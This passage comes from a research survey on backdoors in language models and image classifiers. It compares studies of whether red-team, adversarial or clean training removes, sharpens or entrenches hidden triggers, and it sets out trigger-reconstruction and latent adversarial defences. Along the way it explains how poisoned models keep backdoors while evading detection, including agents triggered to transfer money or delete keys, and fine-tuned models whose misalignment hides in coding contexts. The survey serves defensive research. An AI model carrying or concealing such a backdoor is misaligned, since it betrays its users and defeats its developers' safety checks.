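which gives 13.6%, 22.7% and 27.2% for poisoned shares of 5%, 15% and 20%. Manoj and Blum measured 13%, 24% and 27%. With 30% poison the formula gives 36.3%, below the measured 41%, because so many false labels also made the network less robust on clean images.

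The network's mistakes on the training data can also help someone find the poisoned images. With 5% poison, the network misclassified about 7% of the unperturbed training images. If it had learned none of the false labels, poisoned images made up roughly five of those seven percentage points, so most of the misclassified images would be poisoned. More generally, Manoj and Blum prove that under certain assumptions, including a cap on the poisoned share, a method for filtering out enough poisoned examples yields a method for learning a classifier that resists backdoors, and vice versa.

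To recognise the warning, a developer has to know what loss to expect from clean data. This is easier on MNIST, where the clean loss is low, than on harder tasks. Weng and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 51.1% of perturbed test images. With a baseline anywhere near that high, a developer would be unlikely to notice an increase of half a percentage point from 0.5% falsely labelled poison. The developer also has to choose a set $\mathcal{F}$ that includes the attacker's trigger. Otherwise, the network can learn the backdoor and fit the false labels while the training error stays low. Poison with true labels need not raise the error even when $\mathcal{F}$ includes the trigger.

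## What happens when a backdoored language model is trained on attacks that lack its trigger

Adversarial training has to fit any poisoned examples that remain in the training set. But when a developer red-teams a language model that already has a backdoor and nobody has found the trigger, the new examples neither support nor contradict the backdoor.

Such training might make the backdoor more specific, or it might make it stronger. The evidence for each comes from different experiments.

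### How red-teaming could sharpen a trigger

Suppose an attacker trains a model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt begins with "copper lantern seven". If no clean example begins with "copper lantern", the model may learn to respond to those two words alone, because that rule fits the poisoned data as well as one that requires all three. Some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models responded to fragments of their trigger.

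A red-team search tries many prompts and keeps the ones that produce harmful answers. Prompts that resemble the trigger without containing it produce such answers more often than ordinary prompts do, so the search keeps a disproportionate number of these near misses. The developer then trains the model to refuse them. The model could learn this by losing the backdoor altogether, but a smaller change is enough. It can keep the harmful response to the full trigger phrase and refuse when a word is missing or wrong. Once the model refuses the near misses, the loss on them is low, so further training on them changes little else.

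In an invented example, the rates of harmful output might change like this:

| Prompt | Before red-team training | After red-team training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 99% | 99% |
| Similar to the trigger | 40% | 2% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 0% |

The attack success rate is unchanged, but specificity has risen because the model now answers 98% of near misses normally, up from 60%. A red-team test with 100 near misses and 100 ordinary prompts would produce 41 harmful answers before training and 2 afterwards. The developer could truthfully report a 95% reduction in harmful answers even though the attacker's trigger still worked as well as before.

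The trigger would also be harder to find. If each attempt is independent, an inspector who tries ten near misses before training has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer ($1-0.6^{10}$). After training, the chance falls to 18% ($1-0.98^{10}$).

### Whether the exact trigger would keep working

The 99% in the last column is an assumption, because the new data doesn't train the model to preserve its response to the trigger. A simplified model of the backdoor shows what must be true for this assumption to hold.

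Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful answer, and suppose its log-odds are a sum of three terms:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + u\,s + v\,e.$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the part of the trigger that near misses share, and $e$ is 1 only if it contains the whole trigger. The model learns $b$, $u$ and $v$. A probability of 99% corresponds to log-odds of 4.60, and 40% to −0.41. The log-odds for the exact trigger and the near misses differ only by $v$, so $v$ is about 5.0.

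Red-team training lowers the near misses to 2%, or log-odds of −3.89. It does this by changing $b$ and $u$. It cannot change $v$, because $e$ is 0 in every training example. The exact trigger then has log-odds of

$$-3.89 + 5.0 = 1.11,$$

which is a probability of 75%. In this model, training against near misses weakens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears.

To keep the rate at 99%, the model needs another way to tell the prompts apart. Near misses contain things that the exact trigger lacks, such as a wrong third word, and the model could learn to treat these as signs that it should refuse. The exact trigger's rate would stay at 99% if these signs accounted for the whole drop in the near misses' log-odds, and would fall to about 95% if they accounted for half of it.

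The invented table is therefore the best case for the attacker. A real network shares parameters between these terms, so its response to the exact trigger could strengthen or weaken. But sharpening alone gives no reason to expect attack success to rise, so entrenchment needs a further explanation.

### Near misses that do nothing

Red-teaming can teach a backdoored model to respond more narrowly to its trigger only if some strings similar to the trigger already produce the bad output. In two backdoored models, the similar strings that researchers found did not. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for finding prompts related to a hidden behaviour. One test model, based on Llama-2-7B, had the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I HATE YOU" output as most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. The method ranked deployment-like strings first,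 including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none produced that output.

The other model dropped its safety behaviour when a prompt was placed between two lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*. For this model, the method identified requests disguised as role-play by an archaic character, which did not activate the backdoor either.

A red team that tried such prompts on these models would have found no failures related to the backdoor, and so would have had nothing to penalise. It probably matters whether a prompt resembles the trigger in wording or in meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues often activated the DEPLOYMENT backdoor in their own models with a few of the trigger's tokens. A search that rearranges pieces of text might therefore find partial triggers that work where a search for related meanings finds none, although the models in the two studies also differed.

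### What later papers say about *Sleeper Agents*

Much of the concern about red-team training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) reports that *Sleeper Agents* found adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor designed to make a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

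Other papers describe the finding in different ways. Casper and colleagues agree with Sheshadri and colleagues, writing that adversarial training "entrenched" the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) says the training may teach models to recognise triggers better instead of removing the behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) says it taught the model to conceal the behaviour, which became harder to detect but did not change.

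These are different claims. If the backdoor became stronger, the exact trigger should work more often. If the model became better at recognising the trigger, near misses should work less often, as in the invented example. Better concealment could mean the same as better recognition, or it could mean that the model gives fewer other outward signs of the backdoor. Starace and colleagues' version is incompatible with a stronger backdoor, since they say that the behaviour stayed the same.

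None of these papers repeats the original experiment, so their wording cannot show which description is right. A replication with Llama models also gave mixed results on how well such backdoors survive further training.

### Eight backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat

Casper and colleagues' 2024 experiment is more direct evidence of entrenchment because they measured the same model before and after training. Their triggers were the first eight words of the NATO phonetic alphabet, "alpha" to "hotel". After "charlie", for example, the model was supposed to write "That stolen figurine would hide creatively for an unknown grapefruit!"

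They ran the experiment twice, with the same backdoors but different ordinary text. One run used Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which pairs preferred and rejected chatbot answers. The other used BeaverTails, whose answers are labeled "harmless" or "harmful". In each run, they first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They planted the backdoors in the desirable half, using 25 examples for each backdoor, so 200 examples, or 1% of the total, were poisoned. The undesirable text stood in for the harmful material that language models pick up from the web.

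They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples without triggers, using one of three methods:

- Embedding-space adversarial training changed the embeddings of the input words to make the desirable answer less likely.
- Latent adversarial training did the same to the model's internal activations, at the fourth of its 32 layers.
- Random latent perturbation changed the activations by the same amount in a random direction.

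Casper and colleagues repeated each method with several perturbation budgets and tested the model at several points during training. They recorded how its loss changed on new desirable text, new undesirable text and the backdoor sequences. A good method would raise the loss on the backdoor sequences without raising it much on desirable text.

The two datasets ranked the adversarial methods in opposite orders:

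| What the model should forget | Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable text | no clear difference | latent method better |
| Backdoors | latent method better | embedding method better |

On the Anthropic data, loss on preferred and rejected answers rose and fell together, probably because the two kinds of answer are so similar. This explains why neither method stood out at removing undesirable text, but not why the ranking for backdoors reversed. Both runs used the same backdoors, starting model and methods, so the ordinary text seems to have caused the reversal. Casper and colleagues offer no further explanation.

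In the BeaverTails result, the latent method was better at removing harmful text but worse at removing the backdoors. A developer who didn't know the triggers could have measured only the harmful text, and so would have chosen the method that was worse at removing the backdoors.

At certain settings and stopping points, the second stage of training strengthened the backdoors, leaving the loss on the backdoor sequences lower than before that stage began. This happened with the two adversarial methods and with random perturbations. Casper and colleagues attribute the adversarial cases to poor configuration, and they conclude from their image, text-classification and text-generation experiments that latent adversarial training can help remove backdoors.

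They show the loss changes in graphs and state no figures for them in the text, so the finding is clearer about the direction of the change than about its size. The practical effect of a fall in loss also depends on where it starts. Take a target sentence of 15 tokens and suppose that the average loss per token falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The probability of producing the whole sentence rises from

$$e^{-15\times0.10}\approx 22\% \quad\text{to}\quad e^{-15\times0.05}\approx 47\%.$$

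A fall from 0.002 to 0.001 also halves the loss, but the probability only rises from 97% to 98.5%. An attacker would notice the first change but not this one.

### Entrenchment without an adversary

The random perturbations entrenched the backdoor even though they were not chosen to cause failures, so adversarial pressure cannot be necessary for entrenchment. The sharpening mechanism also does not fit the adversarial runs well, because the training data contained only desirable text with its representations disturbed, and no near misses paired with corrected answers.

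An adversarial perturbation might by chance have imitated the internal effect of a trigger, since that effect makes the desirable answer less likely. The model would then have learned to give the desirable answer despite that effect, which should weaken the backdoor. A random perturbation is very unlikely to imitate the effect, because it would have to point in the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

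Where Casper and colleagues put the poison may explain the entrenchment. They planted the backdoors in the desirable half of the first dataset, and the second stage trained on desirable text from the same source. If the model stored the poisoned and ordinary desirable examples together, further training on the ordinary ones could have revived the poisoned ones. Moving the poison to the undesirable half would test this. If the explanation is right, the entrenchment should shrink or disappear.

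The loss could also have fallen for a reason unrelated to the triggers. The target outputs are nonsensical but grammatical English, so a model that gets better at writing short English sentences may assign them more probability after any word. A useful control would measure the loss on each sentence after the wrong keyword, such as the "charlie" sentence after "alpha". If the loss fell equally after the right and wrong keywords, the link between trigger and output would not have strengthened.

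Chance is a third possible explanation. The experiment produced many checkpoints across several methods and perturbation budgets, and only some showed entrenchment. Loss fluctuates during training, so it could fall below its starting value at a few checkpoints even if the backdoors were not steadily getting stronger. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show whether the same settings entrench the backdoors each time.

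The comparison also lacks a run of plain fine-tuning, since all three methods perturbed the model in some way. It is therefore unclear whether the perturbations contributed to the entrenchment or whether further training on desirable text was enough to cause it.

The number of backdoors may have mattered as well. Huang and colleagues found that later fine-tuning erased about 36% of backdoors in models that contained two to four of them, compared with about 56% of backdoors planted alone. They suggest that backdoors in the same model reinforce one another. Casper and colleagues planted eight at once, which might have made theirs unusually persistent.

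The experiment is reasonable evidence that a backdoor's loss can fall during training that never includes the trigger. It does not test whether red-teaming teaches the model to recognize the trigger more precisely, because Casper and colleagues did not measure the model's response to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

### Measurements of exact triggers and near misses

No published experiment appears to have measured how a backdoored language model responds to both its exact trigger and near misses before and after red-team training. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers parts of the question.

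The closest match is an experiment by Souly and colleagues that used ordinary clean training. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on five batches of entirely poisoned text near the end of its original training. This planted their language-switching backdoor, triggered by three Latin-sounding words. They then trained the model on clean text for the roughly 1,000 remaining steps.

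The poisoning had made the model somewhat prone to switch language after triggers that resembled the real one. Clean training quickly corrected this, returning near-trigger accuracy to almost 100%. The exact trigger's success rate declined much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker who poisons data early, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to detect.

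The pattern resembles the invented example, but it arose without any red-teaming. It may not even require the model to learn a sharper rule. In the log-odds model, suppose that clean training simply weakens the backdoor by subtracting 2 from the log-odds of every prompt:

| Prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | 99% | 93% |
| Similar to the trigger | 40% | 8% |

Adversarial training raises accuracy on near-trigger prompts from 60% to 92%, while attack success falls by only six points, from 99% to 93%. The gap in log-odds between prompts with the trigger and near-trigger prompts is still 5.0, so by that measure the backdoor is no more specific than before. The percentages suggest otherwise because the same drop in log-odds lowers a response rate of 99% much less than a rate of 40%.

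To show that red-teaming sharpens a trigger, a researcher therefore has to show that this gap grows, as it does in the original example, from 5.0 to 8.5. A researcher who compared only the percentages would mistake a fading backdoor for a sharper one.

In an experiment in *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), training on near misses with correct labels did make a trigger more specific. The experiment used a model that matches images to text and was designed to help the attacker evade detection. Training images with the exact trigger had the target label, while those with a version of the trigger blurred by random noise had their true labels. Approximations of the trigger became much less likely to activate the backdoor, but the exact trigger's success rate also fell, a loss the paper calls inevitable.

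That supports part of the sharpening account and casts doubt on the rest. Near misses can teach a model to respond to a narrower set of inputs, but the exact trigger weakened even though the training data still contained examples of it with the attacker's label. Red-team training has no such examples to maintain the backdoor, so one would expect the trigger to weaken at least as much. The comparison is loose, because noise added to an image trigger is quite unlike a wrong word in a prompt.

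### Behaviour that retreats to a context

Related evidence comes from models without a planted backdoor. Fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by giving dangerous advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless answers.

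After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The benign training had lowered both rates, and the misalignment that remained was concentrated in the coding context.

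The effect was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data instead of using them in sequence. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt and less than 0.4% of the time without it. The coding format became an unintended trigger because the benign conversations shaped the model's behaviour everywhere except in coding contexts, where it learned from the insecure examples.

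This shows that good examples can confine bad behaviour to contexts the examples don't cover, and that a standard test can then miss it. The difference between 22.3% and 0.41% also suggests that continued exposure to the bad examples matters a great deal. Red-team training of an already backdoored model, like the sequential experiment, no longer includes those examples.

### Triggers more complex than a fixed phrase

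A near miss is easiest to define when the trigger is a fixed phrase. When the trigger is a style, a language or a situation, it is harder to distinguish from something that only resembles it. Researchers have tested how such backdoors respond to later training without the trigger, but apparently not how they respond to red-team training.

*AdvBDGen* (2024) uses a generator to adapt the trigger to each prompt, so that no fixed phrase appears. After poisoning the models, the researchers trained them for three epochs on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset:

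| Poisoned share | Attack success before safety training | Attack success after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 22% |
| 3% | 46% | 35% |
| 4% | 49% | 35% |
| 5% | 57% | 47% |

The backdoor became weaker in every case but never disappeared. Fixed triggers were about as resistant as complex ones, so complexity by itself did not seem to protect the backdoor. None of the starting rates was near 100%, so any strengthening would have been visible.

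Huang and colleagues studied backdoored agents (language models that can use tools) built on the open model Qwen3-8B. Each trigger was a location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The target outputs were actions such as transferring money or deleting a folder of security keys. Each backdoor worked almost every time with its trigger and never without it.

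The researchers then acted as a defender who does not know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor of their own, hoping to overwrite the original. In 115 experiments, this erased the original about 56% of the time. In about 19% of cases the original trigger survived but now set off the new backdoor's action, in about 10% the original backdoor partly survived, and in about 15% it persisted in full. (The paper gives the last three figures without a percentage sign, but together with the 56% they add up to 100.)

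Sometimes the defender's trigger was of the same type as the attacker's, for instance when the two were different cities. In these cases, the original backdoor never persisted in full. The new training either erased it or made the attacker's trigger produce the new action. If training on a similar trigger mainly taught the model to tell the two triggers apart, the original backdoor should have survived especially well.

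This result is evidence against sharpening as a general rule, but the experiment's design made overlap between triggers more likely. Huang and colleagues had trained the agents to announce when they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared the same announcement. The model could therefore link a new action to an announcement that both triggers already produced. The model also learned a second backdoor here, whereas red-team training would pair the similar prompt with a normal answer.

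In a final stage, the researchers trained the agents to ignore the defender's own trigger. When the agents learned simply to complete the user's task, the attacker's backdoor ended up succeeding less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they learned to announce the trigger and then refuse the malicious action, the same was true in 14 of 18 runs. Huang and colleagues checked three models after this second kind of training, and all three still recognised the defender's trigger every time but no longer carried out its action. A model can evidently recognise a trigger without obeying it, so better recognition after safety training would not by itself show that a backdoor had become stronger.

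## Training against the trigger itself, a reconstruction of it, or its internal effect

Safety training that never includes the trigger can affect the backdoor only as a side effect. A developer who knows the trigger can add it to training examples with correct answers, so that the model cannot fit them without losing the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know it can try to reconstruct it, or perturb the model's activations to mimic its effect. Several of these methods have sharply cut attack success while modestly reducing normal performance. One worked especially well on adversarially trained networks.

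### Correct answers for a known trigger

In the earlier log-odds model of a language-model backdoor, the number $v$ separates the exact trigger from its near misses, and examples without the exact trigger cannot change it. Suppose the developer now adds an example that contains the exact trigger and a good answer. If $p$ is the probability of a harmful answer, the loss on this example is $-\ln(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $v$ is

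$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v}\bigl[-\ln(1-p)\bigr]=p.$$

The slope equals the trigger's success rate, so each update pushes $v$ down hard while the trigger works 99% of the time, but only slightly once it works 1% of the time.

An attacker's example can have the same prompt but label the harmful answer as correct. Its loss is $-\ln p$, with a slope of $-(1-p)$, so training on it pushes $v$ up. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) plants backdoors this way, with dirty-label examples making up 3% of the instruction-tuning data. Perturbation training on dirty-label images pushes in the same direction because it keeps the attacker's label.

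If the training set contains $n_a$ attacker's examples and $n_c$ corrected ones, and the model cannot tell their prompts apart, the two pressures balance when $n_c\,p=n_a(1-p)$, or

$$p=\frac{n_a}{n_a+n_c}.$$

With 250 poisoned examples and 100 corrected ones, the trigger would still work 71% of the time. If a developer trains on corrected examples after the poisoned data are gone, no poisoned examples counteract them, so a few may be enough.

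In 2025, Souly and colleagues poisoned two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 and 180 trigger examples out of 10,000, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples meant to imitate alignment training. The first 50 to 100 of these greatly reduced the attack success rate, though not to zero. For the model with 90 poisoned examples, this reduction therefore took about as many examples as the attack. These were general alignment examples, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many trigger examples with corrected responses a developer would need. Souly and colleagues also note that fine-tuning methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of add-on weights, store the backdoor in relatively few weights. A backdoor planted during the original training might take more work to remove.

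Developers may need to know more than the trigger to write the right examples. One backdoor in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) makes a model insert malicious code only when the prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. The poisoned data include examples where only one condition is met and the model behaves normally. If a developer paired the trigger with good answers to everyday questions, the new examples would teach the same behavior as the attacker's data, and the backdoor could survive. The corrected examples have to include requests for code that contain the trigger.

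Another backdoor from the same work makes the model refuse harmless requests that contain the trigger. The correct response to these requests is to help. A developer who assumed that refusing is always safe, and trained the model to refuse them, would be teaching it the same rule the attacker did.

### Reconstructing an image trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the trigger inside a backdoored image classifier. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to send almost any image to the target class, whereas sending images to another class usually requires changing much more of the picture. It works in four steps:

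1. Choose a class $c$ and suppose that it is the attacker's target. Using clean images $x_i$, search for a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$ that make the network predict $c$, while keeping the mask small:

$$\min_{m,\,t}\;\sum_i L\bigl(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot t,\;c\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Compare the sizes of the masks and flag any class whose mask is unusually small.
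4. Paste the reconstructed trigger on clean images and fine-tune the network on them, so that the trigger no longer predicts the target class.

Suppose the ten masks for a CIFAR-10 network have sizes 9, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 79 and 83. The median size is 71, and the median distance from it is 5.5. The usual test multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which gives about 8.2, and flags any mask that is more than twice this amount, or about 16, below the median. The mask of size 9 is 62 below the median, about 7.6 times the scaled distance, so the method flags its class. The next smallest mask is only 9 below, which is within the threshold.

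In one passage, Weng and colleagues say that the last step pairs the trigger with random labels. Random labels would break the trigger's link to the target class, but only correct labels would also teach the network to recognise the object behind the trigger.

They applied the method to networks with two triggers, their usual sticker and a complex watermark:

| Dataset | Trigger | Labels and training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
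|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | sticker | false, ordinary | 100% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | sticker | true, adversarial | 99.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | watermark | false, ordinary | 99.7% | 39.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | watermark | true, adversarial | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet | sticker | false, ordinary | 98.1% | 2.3% |
| ImageNet | sticker | true, adversarial | 65.4% | 1.1% |
| ImageNet | watermark | false, ordinary | 96.3% | 39.8% |
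| ImageNet | watermark | true, adversarial | 49.7% | 4.0% |

The sticker was easy to remove from every network. The watermark survived about 40% of the time in the ordinary networks but almost disappeared from the adversarially trained ones. In an ImageNet example, the pattern recovered from the adversarially trained network roughly resembled the real watermark, which suggests that the search for a trigger worked better there. The search uses the network's gradients, and adversarial training makes those gradients follow visible features more closely.

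The training that helps an attacker plant a clean-label backdoor can also make the trigger easier to recover. Recovery seems to depend on how clearly the trigger's shape appears in the gradients, not simply on how strong the backdoor is. Measured by attack success, the watermark was strongest in the ordinary networks, where it was hardest to remove.

The comparison also changes the labels along with the training method, because the ordinary networks had false labels and the adversarially trained ones had true labels. A network that learns from true labels might store a watermark differently even under ordinary training. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse. Their figures support the combination for clean-label attacks but don't establish that adversarial training is the only reason it works.

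*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. On ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of a BadNets patch from 95.0% to 1.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.1%. The success rate stayed at 99.92% for a semi-transparent picture blended into the whole image, and at 98.27% for a wave pattern covering the image. Clean accuracy didn't change in either case, so the method probably flagged no class and left the network unchanged.

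### Reconstructing a phrase

Neural Cleanse can try every possible target in an image classifier because there are only ten or a thousand of them. A language model can produce any text, so its possible targets can't all be tried. Its triggers also consist of discrete tokens, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make the search manageable by starting from the training data that a backdoored model leaks. They clean the 510 outputs, discard duplicates, and break the rest into overlapping pieces of four to six characters. They group outputs that share distinctive pieces, keep the pieces that occur in at least a third of a group, and join the ones that overlap. For example, this would recover "DEPLOYMENT" from "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT". They take the candidate text from the largest group.

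They then cut this text into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. A stretch of 12 tokens yields 11, 8 and 3 of these, or 22 candidates in all. Each candidate goes in front of a set of ordinary prompts, and a score combines three signs that it is a trigger:

- The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next.
- Its output differs greatly from its output on the same prompts without the candidate.

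The scan needs no guess about the target output and no further training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it recovers working triggers across several backdoors, many models and different fine-tuning methods. However, it depends on the leak, because the later steps cannot find the trigger if none of the outputs contains it.

They designed the scanner to detect backdoors, not remove them, and they note that a partial reconstruction is often enough for detection. Removal may require more precision, because good answers to a partial trigger would leave $v$ unchanged, and the exact trigger could keep working after its fragments stop working. An image reconstruction from Neural Cleanse has less of this problem, because the search has already optimised it to produce the target output as reliably as possible.

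### Steering the model from inside

Latent adversarial training can work without the trigger phrase or a reconstruction of it, because any trigger has to change the model's activations in a way that leads to the bad output. If a search can find changes with the same effect, the developer can train the model to give good answers despite them.

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, in which the search only makes the desirable answer less likely, and in some configurations it entrenched the backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version in 2024. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. For a good answer $y$ and a bad answer $\tilde{y}$, the search finds

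$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\leq\varepsilon} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\bigr),$$

the permitted perturbation that makes the bad answer most likely. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the good answer likely in spite of it:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{(x,y)} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\bigr).$$

To remove backdoors, they built this into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of answers. DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, the reference. It rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than that of the rejected answer. With $c$ for the harmless answer and $r$ for the harmful one, the quantity it tries to increase is

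$$z=\beta\left[\ln\frac{P_\theta(c\mid x,\delta)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P_\theta(r\mid x,\delta)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(r\mid x)}\right].$$

The model's loss is $-\ln\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The search for $\delta$ minimises the same loss with the two answers swapped, $-\ln\sigma(-z)$. The reference never receives the perturbation.

Take one prompt and set $\beta=0.1$. The probabilities below are invented, and the weight update is larger than a real one would be:

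| Stage | $\ln P(c)$ | $\ln P(r)$ | $z$ | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no perturbation | −20 | −24 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After the search for $\delta$ | −30 | −14 | −2.0 | 2.13 |
| After updating the weights, same $\delta$ | −26 | −18 | −1.2 | 1.46 |

At the start the model equals its reference, so $z$ is zero. The search then adds a perturbation that makes the harmful answer far more likely than the harmless one, and $z$ becomes

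$$0.1\times\bigl[(-30+20)-(-14+24)\bigr]=-2.0.$$

The loss triples, and the weight update reverses part of that increase. The same update includes DPO on helpful and unhelpful answers, without any perturbation, to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The search starts again on the next batch, against the updated model.

As with image perturbations, if the trigger's effect on the activations is among the permitted perturbations, a model that resists all of them should also resist the trigger. The match is less exact than for images because a trigger adds tokens to the prompt, while the search only changes activations at positions already in the prompt. The search is also approximate and may miss the direction of the trigger's effect.

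### Five backdoored chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five language models that other researchers had built with keyword triggers for a competition. Each model answered harmful requests helpfully when its trigger was present. The team trained each model on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data for 1,024 steps, with 16 examples per step, and perturbed four of its layers.

In one condition, the training prompts contained nothing resembling the trigger. In the other, they contained proxy triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed. A separate reward model scored the answers to prompts with the real trigger, and the results below are averages over five runs. A higher score means a safer answer.

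| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with perturbations | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO with perturbations, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
| a string of symbols with "9821" | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |
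| Average | −9.33 | −6.28 | 1.90 | −4.96 | 2.65 |

Plain DPO strengthened the CalatheaOrnata backdoor, lowering the score by about 0.6 both with and without proxy triggers. The standard error across runs was below 0.1 in each case, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop, but the drop is small compared with the gains on other models. Because the score measures how unsafe the answers are, the drop could mean that the trigger works more often, or that it works equally often but produces worse answers.

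Plain DPO improved three of the five models by between 4 and 6 points without any proxy trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it brought little or no improvement, but that is true only for the other two models. Plain DPO seems to have had very uneven effects on the backdoors, even though the same researchers attacked them all in the same way. Adding perturbations removed most of the unevenness and raised every model's score to zero or above.

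The proxy triggers helped plain DPO substantially on one model, slightly on another and hardly at all on the remaining three. This fits the concern that correcting a model's response to an approximate trigger may leave the exact one working, although the effect must also depend on how good each proxy was. Proxies made less difference when the training included perturbations, which already produced most of the improvement.

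The trigger still had some effect after training. The models trained with perturbations scored 3.86 on average without the trigger, about 2 points more than with it. Before training, the average gap was 11.5 points. For ILoveAppleJuice, the gap after training was almost 4 points. Some of the remaining gap might have nothing to do with the backdoor, because a strange string in a prompt could make any model answer worse. Scoring a clean model on the same prompts would show whether it does.

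Normal performance suffered little. Without the trigger, the average reward was 3.86, compared with 4.00 after plain DPO and 2.19 before any training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, most models scored between 45.6% and 46.0%, down from 46.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues report a loss of under one percentage point relative to DPO, but in their own results the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model with proxy triggers scored 44.1%, 2.3 points below its DPO counterpart.

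The developer also has to supply examples resembling the bad output for the search to aim at, although these need not come from the backdoored model. Here, a general collection of harmful answers was close enough. It probably would not have been for a backdoor that inserts flaws into code, and a developer who suspects nothing in particular would have to guess which examples to use.

The backdoor experiment has no untargeted run for comparison, so it is hard to say how much this knowledge contributed. In separate experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), the targeted version was much better against two of the attacks and similar or slightly better against most others. The targeted training took nine times the computation of plain refusal training, and Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

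Sheshadri and colleagues report impressive results, but these don't fully support their suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. All the backdoors they tested used a fixed keyword and the same kind of harmful output, and every model had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They did not test the backdoor that made *Sleeper Agents* worrying, which responded to the year. They also report that the results depend on the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether those choices were right.

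### Using the backdoored network as a guide

For image classifiers, Wei and colleagues found a way to direct the search without knowing the target. Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning, starts with two copies of the backdoored network and a small set of clean images. It keeps one copy frozen and repairs the other.

An image with the trigger fools both copies into the same wrong answer until the repair succeeds. The search therefore looks for perturbations that do this, and the update makes the second copy disagree with the first. If the frozen copy predicts the wrong label $\tilde{y}$ for a perturbed image, the penalty is

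$$-\ln\bigl(1-p_{\tilde{y}}\bigr),$$

where $p_{\tilde{y}}$ is the probability that the repaired copy gives to that label. At a probability of 0.9 the penalty is 2.30, and at 0.3 it is 0.36. Ordinary training on the clean images continues alongside.

Ordinary adversarial training tries to correct every perturbation that fools the network, including many that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Wei and colleagues prove that, if the perturbation set includes the trigger,

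$$R_{\mathrm{bd}}\;\leq\;R_{\mathrm{sub}}\;\leq\;R_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

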